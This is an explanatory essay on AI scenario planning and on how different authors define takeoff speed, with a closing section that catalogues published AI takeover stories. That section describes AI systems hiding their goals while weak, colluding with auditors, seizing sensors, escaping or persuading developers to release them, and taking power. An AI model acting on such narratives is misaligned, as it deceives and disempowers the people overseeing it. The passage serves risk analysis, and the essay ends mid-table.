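# Scenario catalogues and takeoff-speed categories in AI safety: what they are for and how far they should guide planning

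## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go. Researchers, think tanks and governments write scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) because they have to make decisions about a technology with no close precedent. They often publish these scenarios in sets, or catalogues, sorted by features such as how fast AI systems improve, who controls them and whether they stay under control. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for instance, contains five. Other writers prefer a storyline, a single scenario told in detail as a dated sequence of events. *AI 2027* (2025) is a well-known example.

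Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses roughly this one, but the expert surveys it reviews are about machines that outperform humans at every task. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its economic effects accelerate sharply. Authors disagree on how to measure its speed.

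### One development in four forms

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely something is to happen, that can later be checked against events. A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, without a claim that they will. A plan is a statement of what someone intends to do. A scenario describes a course of events and explains why one step leads to the next, but its author need not say how likely it is.

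The table illustrates the difference with an example that starts from a trend in AI models' time horizons. The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For software tasks and a success rate of about 50 per cent, the Government Office for Science gives METR's figures as roughly four minutes in March 2024 and twelve hours in February 2026. The probability, the story and the ministry in the table are invented.

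| Form | The development, written in that form |
|---|---|
| Projection | The time horizon grew 180-fold in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. If that pace holds for another year, the figure for February 2027 will be about 180 hours, which is four and a half working weeks. |
| Forecast | There is a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will complete, without help, at least half of a fixed set of software projects that each take a skilled engineer a month. |
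| Scenario | In 2027 companies hand month-long software projects to AI systems. They stop hiring junior engineers, and the senior ones approve far more code than they can read. A flaw that nobody noticed spreads through the payment system, and the government learns that only two firms know enough to repair it. |
| Plan | The finance ministry will train thirty engineers to review AI-written code by March 2027, and will reopen its supplier contracts once an AI system finishes a multi-week project unaided. |

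Running the projection again with a slower and a faster doubling time produces two more forecasts, though many people would call the three results scenarios. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, a 2005 article on the oil company's practice, warns against this confusion with the example of oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. Those are two forecasts under different assumptions, with no account of how the world came to be that way.

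Forecasts can be scored once their outcomes are known. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over many forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The 60 per cent forecast in the table would score 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it did not, while a person who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to the AI governance researchers at Convergence Analysis, the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.207 on AI questions, which is better than always answering 50 per cent, but not by much.

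Nobody can do the same calculation for a scenario. A scenario is useful if it improves a decision, whether or not its events happen. Even if nothing in the payment-system story ever happens, the story may still have been useful if it prompted the ministry to train people who could read the code. But if every detail comes true and the ministry had done nothing differently, the story was useless. This test is reasonable but hard to apply, since nobody can observe what the same ministry would have decided without the scenario. It also makes it easy for authors to dismiss criticism, because whatever happens they can reply that they were not predicting.

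### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

Ordinary usage is looser than these definitions. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006) sort scenarios by the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", explorative scenarios answer "what can happen?", and normative scenarios answer "how can a specific target be reached?" They include predictive scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way, though they concede that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have objected. A predictive scenario is in effect a forecast, usually with some of its assumptions varied, and should be scored as one.

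Most AI catalogues are explorative. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their policies against them. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers to write stories of about 300 words, set five years ahead, on how generative AI might harm the news. They paid a bonus for the best stories and told the writers to be creative, specific, believable and plausible, but did not list likelihood as a requirement.

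Normative scenarios start from a desired outcome and work back to the present. The AI literature has fewer of these. Convergence Analysis notes that there is much less published work on "theories of victory", accounts of how humanity avoids extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI, than on how things could go wrong.

Futures researchers also call a future possible if nothing known rules it out, plausible if someone can give a believable chain of causes leading to it, probable if it is likely, and preferred if somebody wants it. For example, a treaty that closes every large AI data centre by 2030 is possible, and some people would prefer it, but few would call it probable. It is plausible if a writer can believably explain who would sign it and why.

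Explorative scenarios normally have to be plausible, which is a loose requirement. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of scenario work at Shell by two former employees, describes how the company's planners at first accepted any scenario that nobody could refute by logical argument, but gave this up because it left them with too many. Plausibility is also more closely tied to probability than people who use the criterion tend to suggest. Anyone who discards a scenario as implausible has judged it very unlikely, even if they never write down a number.

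### Deep uncertainty

Planners usually choose scenarios over forecasts because of deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or even the list of possible outcomes. In *Scenarios*, an article on his decade as a senior planner at Shell, Wack (1985) contrasts two kinds of uncertainty that the company's managers faced. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what a well would yield, but they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the risk. They could do nothing with Shell's first scenarios about the politics of oil, which only set out the uncertainties and offered no comparable basis for judgement.

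AI looks more like the second case. Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of some outcome among similar past events. Convergence Analysis points out that there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate how often humanity survives one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, skilled generalist forecasters and subject experts still disagreed about the AI questions after months of debate. More information does not seem to resolve such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

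But some parts of the future are easier to predict than others. Sarma and colleagues also argue that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value. Wack called the foreseeable part of the future its "predetermined elements" and compared it to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which people downstream can work out when the water will reach them. Scenario catalogues contain such elements too, sometimes without identifying them. The Government Office for Science insists that its scenarios are not predictions, yet its key findings include the statement that AI capabilities will continue to increase. That statement is a defensible forecast, and readers should judge it as one.

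### From RAND to Shell

The scenario method came out of American planning for nuclear war. Herman Kahn developed it at RAND, as *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) recounts. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces it from thermonuclear defence projects into company planning in the late 1960s. Kahn had left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on Pierre Wack's papers and British government archives.

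A similar practice was developing in France, led by Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. Wilkinson and Kupers describe the American version as leaning towards probabilities and the French one towards what ought to happen. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland instead wanted scenarios to be plausible above all. Their preference has lasted. A US government report from about 2003 estimated that 85 per cent of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

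Shell's reputation for scenario planning rests on the oil crisis of October 1973, when exporting countries restricted supply and prices quadrupled. In its own anniversary book, the company wrote that the world economy was shocked but "Shell wasn't" (Shell, 2013).

The surviving documents support a more modest version. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, goes through the scenario books one by one in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). A probabilistic forecast from January 1971 included no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The January 1973 scenario book included an "Energy Crisis", but its top price was $6.15, well below the $10 to $12 that Jefferson had privately guessed and that, by his account, proved correct. In May 1973 the planners issued a paper on a single scenario of trouble in the oil market,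 which they called an extreme assumption and urged governments to consider.

Wack's own article describes six scenarios, in two families, that he showed top management in September 1972. One family had a supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. He built the other to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. In its "three-miracles" scenario, oil companies had to make very large finds in every oil province at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30 per cent chance. If those chances were independent, the probability of such finds in three provinces would be 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent. Although Wack distrusted forecasts, he was willing to use probabilities to reject a scenario.

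As forecasts, the scenarios were right about the cause (producers limiting output in their own interest), but they got the date wrong by two years and put the price much too low. The introduction to Wack's article claims only that management was prepared for "the eventuality—if not the timing" of the crisis.

The scenarios' effect on Shell's decisions is harder to establish. Wack admits that in the months after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He thinks the 1973 set did better, but adds that the events of October soon persuaded any managers who still had doubts. Those events presumably persuaded managers at every other oil company too. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts the scenarios really changed Shell's operations, but Turnbull himself argues that Wack's papers show an influence on the company. In one of the better-documented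 cases, the scenarios influenced a decision without improving it. Shell's head of planning credited the early scenario work with the group's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business, which Jefferson calls a costly purchase. Gulf bought the stake back in 1981, after Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

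Some of the rest of the story is legend. Wack places the best-known image from this work, a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, in the 1973 scenarios, before the embargo. Jefferson dates the introduction of "the Rapids" to a book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, dates the start of the Rapids work to 1971 and describes a "mythologization" of the scenarios in the management literature that followed Wack's articles. The warning clearly came before the crisis, but the name "the Rapids" may not have. Other oil companies besides Shell were also telling governments to expect shortages.

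### The uses claimed for AI scenarios

People who write AI scenarios claim much the same benefits for them as Shell's planners did. They say scenarios expose blind spots, the futures that a decision-maker's usual picture of the world leaves out. They say scenarios help test plans, as when Shell had its larger operating companies check their strategies against two disruption scenarios and one optimistic one. They also say scenarios can give early warning. Sarma and colleagues want planners to set triggers in advance, meaning observable events that start a response or a review, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The Government Office for Science adds that scenarios give departments planning for 2030 a shared baseline, with the same futures and the same names for them.

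Persuasion appears less often on such lists, though it was always part of the work. Newland, quoted by Wilkinson and Kupers, said of his job, "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded." Andersson is more critical and interprets Shell's scenarios as a way to convince governments and the public that the multinational oil company had a lasting role. AI developers and campaign groups that publish scenarios also have an interest in what their readers conclude. Each of these uses needs its own evidence, because scenarios may give officials a common vocabulary without improving their plans, or persuade people of something false.

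## What do "slow" and "fast" takeoff measure?

Authors use "slow" and "fast" takeoff to describe different things. Some measure how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Others measure how quickly world output grows, or what share of human work AI could take over. As a result, one author can call a future slow that another would call fast. Anyone comparing scenario catalogues has to check what each author measures and between which start and end points.

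### One system or a whole economy

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic argument for takeoff in 1965. A machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", but he gave no figure for how long this feedback loop would take.

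In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, publicly debated where such a loop would run. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online guide to the terms, describes both positions. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve so quickly that the rest of the world could no longer control it, which is called a "hard takeoff" or "foom". The mechanism he proposed was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps improving its own design, though he later suggested that a hard takeoff did not need it. Hanson thought that one project, or even a small group of projects, was unlikely to get so far ahead of everyone else.

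People often describe Hanson's position as slow takeoff, yet he argued that AI could make the world economy double within months. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him saying that he never disputed that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's. His question was how fast one AI system would grow relative to the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about polarity, or whether one system ends up dominant or many share power. The engineer Eric Drexler later treated polarity as a spectrum, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself. He expects AI to consist of many specialised services, which is closer to Hanson's view.

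Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading since then, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* names the AI researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano holds that view fairly cautiously and gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

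### Calendar time and economic growth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the calendar time from when a system reaches roughly human level to when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He based these categories on what people could do in the time available. A slow takeoff would let governments react and let developers test gradually more powerful systems, while a fast one would leave hardly any time for either.

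Bostrom's start point is hard to identify because AI systems surpass people at some tasks long before they match them at others. The researcher Tobias Baumann proposes avoiding such thresholds and tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of world economic activity.

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* also defines takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would include growth far faster than the world economy has ever experienced. If output never doubles within a year, neither label applies, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff".

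Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether past growth had followed the slow pattern. Using rough estimates of world output, he checked whether each doubling came after an earlier one that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The other, less certain exception falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Even the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this test. If the estimates of prehistoric output are reliable enough, a fast takeoff would be rare but have some precedent.

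Christiano's test can also give a surprising answer when AI improves gradually. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI might account for very little of the economy until just before it becomes transformative, so output would jump even though the technology progressed slowly. A reply to that essay considers a case where AI can replace people completely and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output would have risen from almost nothing to equal human output. Together with ordinary growth, that is enough to double the economy, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

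If AI output quadruples every year instead, takeoff is fast. The one-year doubling begins when AI output is half of human output. Apart from ordinary growth, the economy has grown by only about 50 per cent in the four years before, less than the doubling that a slow takeoff requires. The dividing line between slow and fast is close to a tripling of AI output each year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, cites revenue growth of around 4.1-fold a year at the leading AI companies, from a base of about $20 billion. That is above the line, but the companies would have to sustain that rate for five or six years to reach half of today's world output, and every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

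### Tasks and milestones

In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson starts measuring takeoff at an earlier point than Bostrom does. He measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could complete them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does those tasks. Davidson admits that 20 per cent is a fairly arbitrary starting point and that the percentage would be hard to measure.

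He estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) developers need to train AI that can do all tasks than to train AI that can do 20 per cent of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible. The speed depends on how quickly algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and budgets grow. If human investment alone drives progress at half an order of magnitude a year, his best guess implies that takeoff lasts eight years.

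Modelling human investment more fully, with more of its bottlenecks, lengthens the estimate to twelve years. Including AI's effect on research and economic growth then shortens it to about five, so the estimate depends heavily on how strongly AI accelerates its own development. Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions and got a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth percentile of 0.8 and a ninetieth of 12.5. After allowing for what the model leaves out, he gives nearly the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years.

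The AI Futures Project tracks that acceleration through milestones inside an AI company. The first is an Automated Coder, which can take over a project's coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, so human engineers may still be useful then. The next milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The last is artificial superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

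Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, estimates a 30 per cent chance that the passage from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it takes less than three. The model's estimates with his settings are 26 and 43 per cent. He raised them partly because the model omits the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, classifies takeoffs by what AI is improving. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, it helps build more of them. These loops would run at different speeds, because a company can replace its software within days, while a chip factory takes years to build.

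### One trajectory under seven definitions

Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond all of humanity in four months, inside one laboratory, while world output grows by 4 per cent a year. The table applies each definition to this case.

| Author | Start point | End point | Quantity | Label for the four-month case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine better than any human at designing machines | None given | Feedback from machine intelligence to machine design | Intelligence explosion, if AI designed its successors; no speed |
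| Yudkowsky and Hanson | One system begins to pull ahead | The rest of the world can no longer control it | Ability of one system relative to everyone else's | Hard, if no rival keeps up |
| Bostrom | Roughly human-level AI | AI far beyond all of humanity combined | Calendar time | Moderate |
| Christiano | First four-year doubling of world output | First one-year doubling | Which doubling comes first | None so far |
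| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Calendar time | None; the four months come after the end point |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Calendar time | At least four months; total unknown |
| Forethought | AI begins to improve its software, its chips or their supply | None fixed | Which feedback loops are running | Probably software only |

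At 4 per cent a year the world economy takes almost 18 years to double, so Christiano's definition doesn't classify the takeoff as slow or fast during the four months. If the new AI later makes output double within a year, the takeoff counts as fast in retrospect. If laws or shortages keep the AI out of the economy for good, there has been no takeoff by this measure, even though a superintelligence exists.

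Davidson measures an earlier part of the same history, the approach to human-level AI, which might have taken ten years or ten weeks. His best guess is that superintelligence then follows AGI in less than a year. The four-month case fits that guess, but it could also come after a takeoff that he would define as very gradual.

### Does each improvement come sooner than the last?

Two opposing effects determine whether a feedback loop speeds up or dies away. Better AI does more research, but the easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research to find. A simple model combines both effects.

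Let S be the level of AI software and I the research input accumulated so far. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that I grows at a rate proportional to S, and suppose S = I^r, where r measures the returns to research. Doubling S then requires multiplying I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. The AI doing that research works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

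The next table shows how much the total time for ten doublings depends on r, assuming the first takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

With r above 1, the equations give infinitely good software after a finite time. Real software would reach some limit first, so the model can at most describe the years before that.

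Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r from the history of several kinds of software. Its best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record the tests they run and the playing strength gained from each update. Epoch gets an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, for a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12. In the simple model, an r of 0.83 would make each doubling take about 15 per cent longer than the last, but the range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

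Epoch also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, though never by a statistically significant margin. Epoch had only one average growth rate for each and measured research effort by counting authors on relevant papers. Some of the data also cover reductions in the computing power or number of examples needed to train AI, whereas the model is about reductions in the computing power needed to run it. For comparison, Epoch reports estimates of about 0.25 and 0.32 for research across the whole US economy. At 0.25, each doubling would take eight times as long as the last.

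Language models are the most relevant case, but the data are no better. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for them as well as for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide, and the post describes the measures of research input and output as very imperfect. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident that the evidence favours feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. That is a reasonable case for taking r above 1 seriously, but the estimates cannot rule out values below 1.

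The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of improving research taste. In its median case, if nothing else improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model. In 38 per cent of its simulations, the doublings get shorter. In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 2. Only 17 per cent of the new simulations have doublings that shorten at least that quickly.

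The group attributes most of the change in the number to a new method for estimating how quickly taste improves, rather than to events in the eight months between the two versions. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote both, thinks that disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about any one parameter. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. Precise results from such models should carry little more weight than the guesses used to produce them.

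### Compute and experiments

The simple model assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips. A million automated researchers sharing the same data centre might spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate on this point and notes that influential essays, including *AI 2027*, describe AI reaching superintelligence within a few years through recursive self-improvement. If a shortage of chips slows research severely, those dates are too early.

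Economists describe such bottlenecks with a formula for how well one input can replace another. With two equally weighted inputs, the formula is R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where R is the pace of research, K is computing power and L is research labour. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, R approaches (½)^(1/ρ), so unlimited labour only doubles the pace of research when ρ is −1 but makes it 32 times faster when ρ is −0.2. When ρ is above zero, there is no ceiling. A modest difference in ρ can therefore determine whether a four-month takeoff is possible. Researchers have trouble estimating ρ because AI companies have expanded their staff and computing power together.

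Epoch AI sees some historical evidence for a bottleneck. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more complex algorithms. In that case, software progress might slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Epoch concludes that its data are consistent with an explosion from software alone but do not provide strong evidence for one.

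One reply is that better research taste would get more out of each experiment, so discovery could speed up even with a fixed number of chips. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on this argument. In its model, faster coding matters less and less as experiments become the constraint, while better taste continues to help. Lifland adds that companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. More efficient software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, though Epoch doubts that this would help if the important experiments have to be large. The number of chips would also grow. Epoch considers acceleration likely if AI automates research while companies keep adding computing power, but far less certain from software improvements alone.

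The disagreement is mostly about whether taste improves faster than useful ideas become harder to find. Nobody has observed research with fully automated taste, so the historical data are only indirect evidence. For now, the bottleneck argument is a good reason to doubt that software alone could drive a takeoff in weeks or months, but a much weaker reason to rule out a takeoff over several years, during which the supply of chips can also grow.

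### Suddenness, arrival and diffusion

A takeoff can be very fast without being sudden. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a sudden jump, or discontinuity, by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous pace. On this view, takeoff is continuous if AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress, even if the extrapolated curve is extremely steep. The result also depends on which period one extrapolates from, because someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have underestimated how fast technology advanced in the nineteenth.

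Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that a gradual takeoff can be quick, and that on its graphs the "slow" path is higher than the "fast" one at every point. AI that improves gradually is already powerful before the breakthrough happens on the sudden path, so a slow takeoff in this sense would bring large effects sooner.

Takeoff speed is separate from the date AGI arrives. Someone can expect AGI in 2045 and superintelligence a week later, or AGI next year followed by decades of gradual improvement. In Davidson's model, though, if AGI is easier to build, it arrives earlier and takeoff is faster, partly because developers have more room to increase the share of the world's chips they use for training. The AI Futures model produces a similar correlation. Kokotajlo is unsure that this correlation is right, because a later AGI would arrive in a world with far more computing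 power, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, takes longer still. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to authors forecasting different ones. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Diffusion can't explain the whole 69-year gap, because answers in the survey shifted a good deal with the wording of the questions. Still, respondents clearly expected employers to automate jobs long after laboratories had built machines that could do them.

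### How much time to respond?

Bostrom measures how much time a planner has left once human-level AI exists. If that is four months, a government will have to rely on the laws, staff and emergency powers it already has. Davidson measures the period before that, starting when AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. His median estimate of three years is enough time for new legislation and a budget or two, but his tenth percentile of 0.3 years is not.

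Growth in output, as in Christiano's definition, would give an unmistakable warning in a slow takeoff, because people would live through years of growth at around 19 per cent before the fastest change. It would give no warning in the four-month case. The AI Futures Project's milestones could give an earlier warning, but they occur inside companies, so outsiders may not hear of them. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to develop standard ways of tracking how much of their research is done by AI, but expect companies to hesitate before sharing the results. The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky bears on whether a government would have to deal with one laboratory or an entire industry in the time available.

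The returns to research, r, affect how often a planner should reassess. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, two doublings will finish before the first review at a ministry that reviews its AI policy once a year. The other eight will finish within the following eight months, before the second review.

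## What do catalogues of AI takeover and failure contain?

Researchers sort accounts of AI going wrong by takeoff speed, but also by how many AI systems take part, what goals those systems pursue, who is responsible and how much harm follows. The choice of features affects which dangers a reader notices, and it can leave a serious one out of the catalogue.

### Seven takeover stories

In 2021 the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover. They defined takeover as a future in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Speed, polarity and the kind of misalignment were enough to tell the stories apart. They call a story fast if it includes a sudden jump in capabilities and slow otherwise.

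Misalignment can be outer or inner. In outer misalignment, developers train a system on an objective that fails to capture what they want, and the system pursues that objective. For example, a police AI trained to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. In inner misalignment, the system acquires some other goal during training. If gaining influence often helped it score well, for instance, it may go on seeking influence for its own sake.

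The classic fast-takeoff story is "brain in a box", familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A single system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world otherwise much like today's, and takes control before anyone can respond. In "Flash Economy", by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent within months. They divide the Earth among themselves to avoid conflict, and each runs a large part of one industry. People get free housing and food for a year, but by the second year they can no longer stop the systems from using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

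Paul Christiano wrote three of the slow stories. In part 1 of "What Failure Looks Like", companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems trained on measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as reported life satisfaction. People gradually lose most of their control. In part 2, the systems acquire goals unrelated to their training, behave well while they are weak, and seize power during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack. In "Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story", the systems try to make the world look good to human judges. A factory's AI colludes with its auditors, and engineers patch that problem and many others. Eventually the systems seize their own sensors and kill or disempower anyone who could interfere.

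Critch's "Production Web" resembles Flash Economy but unfolds more slowly. Automated companies trade with one another to maximise output, regardless of human approval, until they exhaust resources that people need to live. In Kokotajlo's "Soft Takeoff", progress is rapid but has no sudden jump. One AI invests in improving itself until it can defeat all its rivals.

| Story | Speed | Polarity | Misaligned behaviour |
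|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, outer version | Fast | Unipolar | Pursues a badly chosen training objective |
| Brain in a box, inner version | Fast | Unipolar | Pursues an arbitrary goal acquired in training |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Multipolar | Outer: maximises production and exchange |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 1 | Slow | Multipolar | Outer: pursues measurable stand-ins for human wishes |
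| Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story | Slow | Multipolar | Outer: makes things look good to human judges |
| Production Web | Slow | Multipolar | Outer: maximises output |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 2 | Slow | Multipolar | Inner: seeks influence for unrelated goals |
| Soft Takeoff | Slow | Unipolar | Outer or inner |

The three variables have two values each, which gives eight combinations, and the stories cover seven of them. The missing one is a fast, multipolar takeover with inner misalignment, in which several superintelligent systems with arbitrary goals appear within months of each other. It is not obviously less plausible than similar combinations.

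Three of the stories involve a slow takeoff, multiple AI systems and outer misalignment. Clarke and Martin rank these by how far the training objective departs from what people want. The further it departs, the sooner control becomes impossible to regain, and the more small disasters occur beforehand as warnings. They guess that the AI systems in part 1 of "What Failure Looks Like" have perhaps an even chance of leaving some people alone. They consider extinction the only likely outcome in "Production Web".

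A follow-up by the same researchers compares the assumptions behind fast and slow takeover stories. Someone writing a fast story has to assume an AI that can overpower the world from almost nothing, but doesn't have to explain why people let this happen, because they have no time to act. In a slow story, people have years of warning, so the writer has to explain why companies keep using AI that has already caused accidents. The usual explanation is strong commercial or military pressure and a weak response from regulators. The AI systems in a slow story can be less capable, because they already run the factories. Readers who find sudden jumps in AI capability implausible still have to decide whether companies and governments would stop in time.

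### Adding up the routes

Refuting one of these stories does little to refute the others. Kaj Sotala made this point systematically in a 2018 book chapter on "disjunctive" scenarios, meaning separate routes to the same outcome. He divided an AI catastrophe into stages and listed several ways each could happen. For example, an AI could get free by escaping from its developers or by talking them into releasing it. A company could also release it for profit, criminals or terrorists for their own ends, or the losing side in a conflict as a last resort.

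Earlier writers concentrated on a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI defeat all opposition. Sotala also considered a lesser "major strategic advantage", enough to cause a catastrophe on the scale of ten million deaths. Human leaders have caused harm on that scale several times without starting with a great advantage over everyone else.

If there are n independent routes and each has probability p, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Five routes at 5 per cent each give about 23 per cent. But the routes are rarely independent. If the same condition decides all five, such as whether developers can build sufficiently powerful AI at all, the total may be little more than 5 per cent. A long list of routes is therefore good evidence against relying on a single safeguard, but weaker evidence that the overall risk is high.

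### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead lists ways humanity could survive. It begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. In each of its four stories, one of these premises is false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
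- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

The philosophers treat these as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If t, c, a and o are the chances that each layer works, given that the ones before it have failed, then

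P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o).

They work this out for five imaginary people.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
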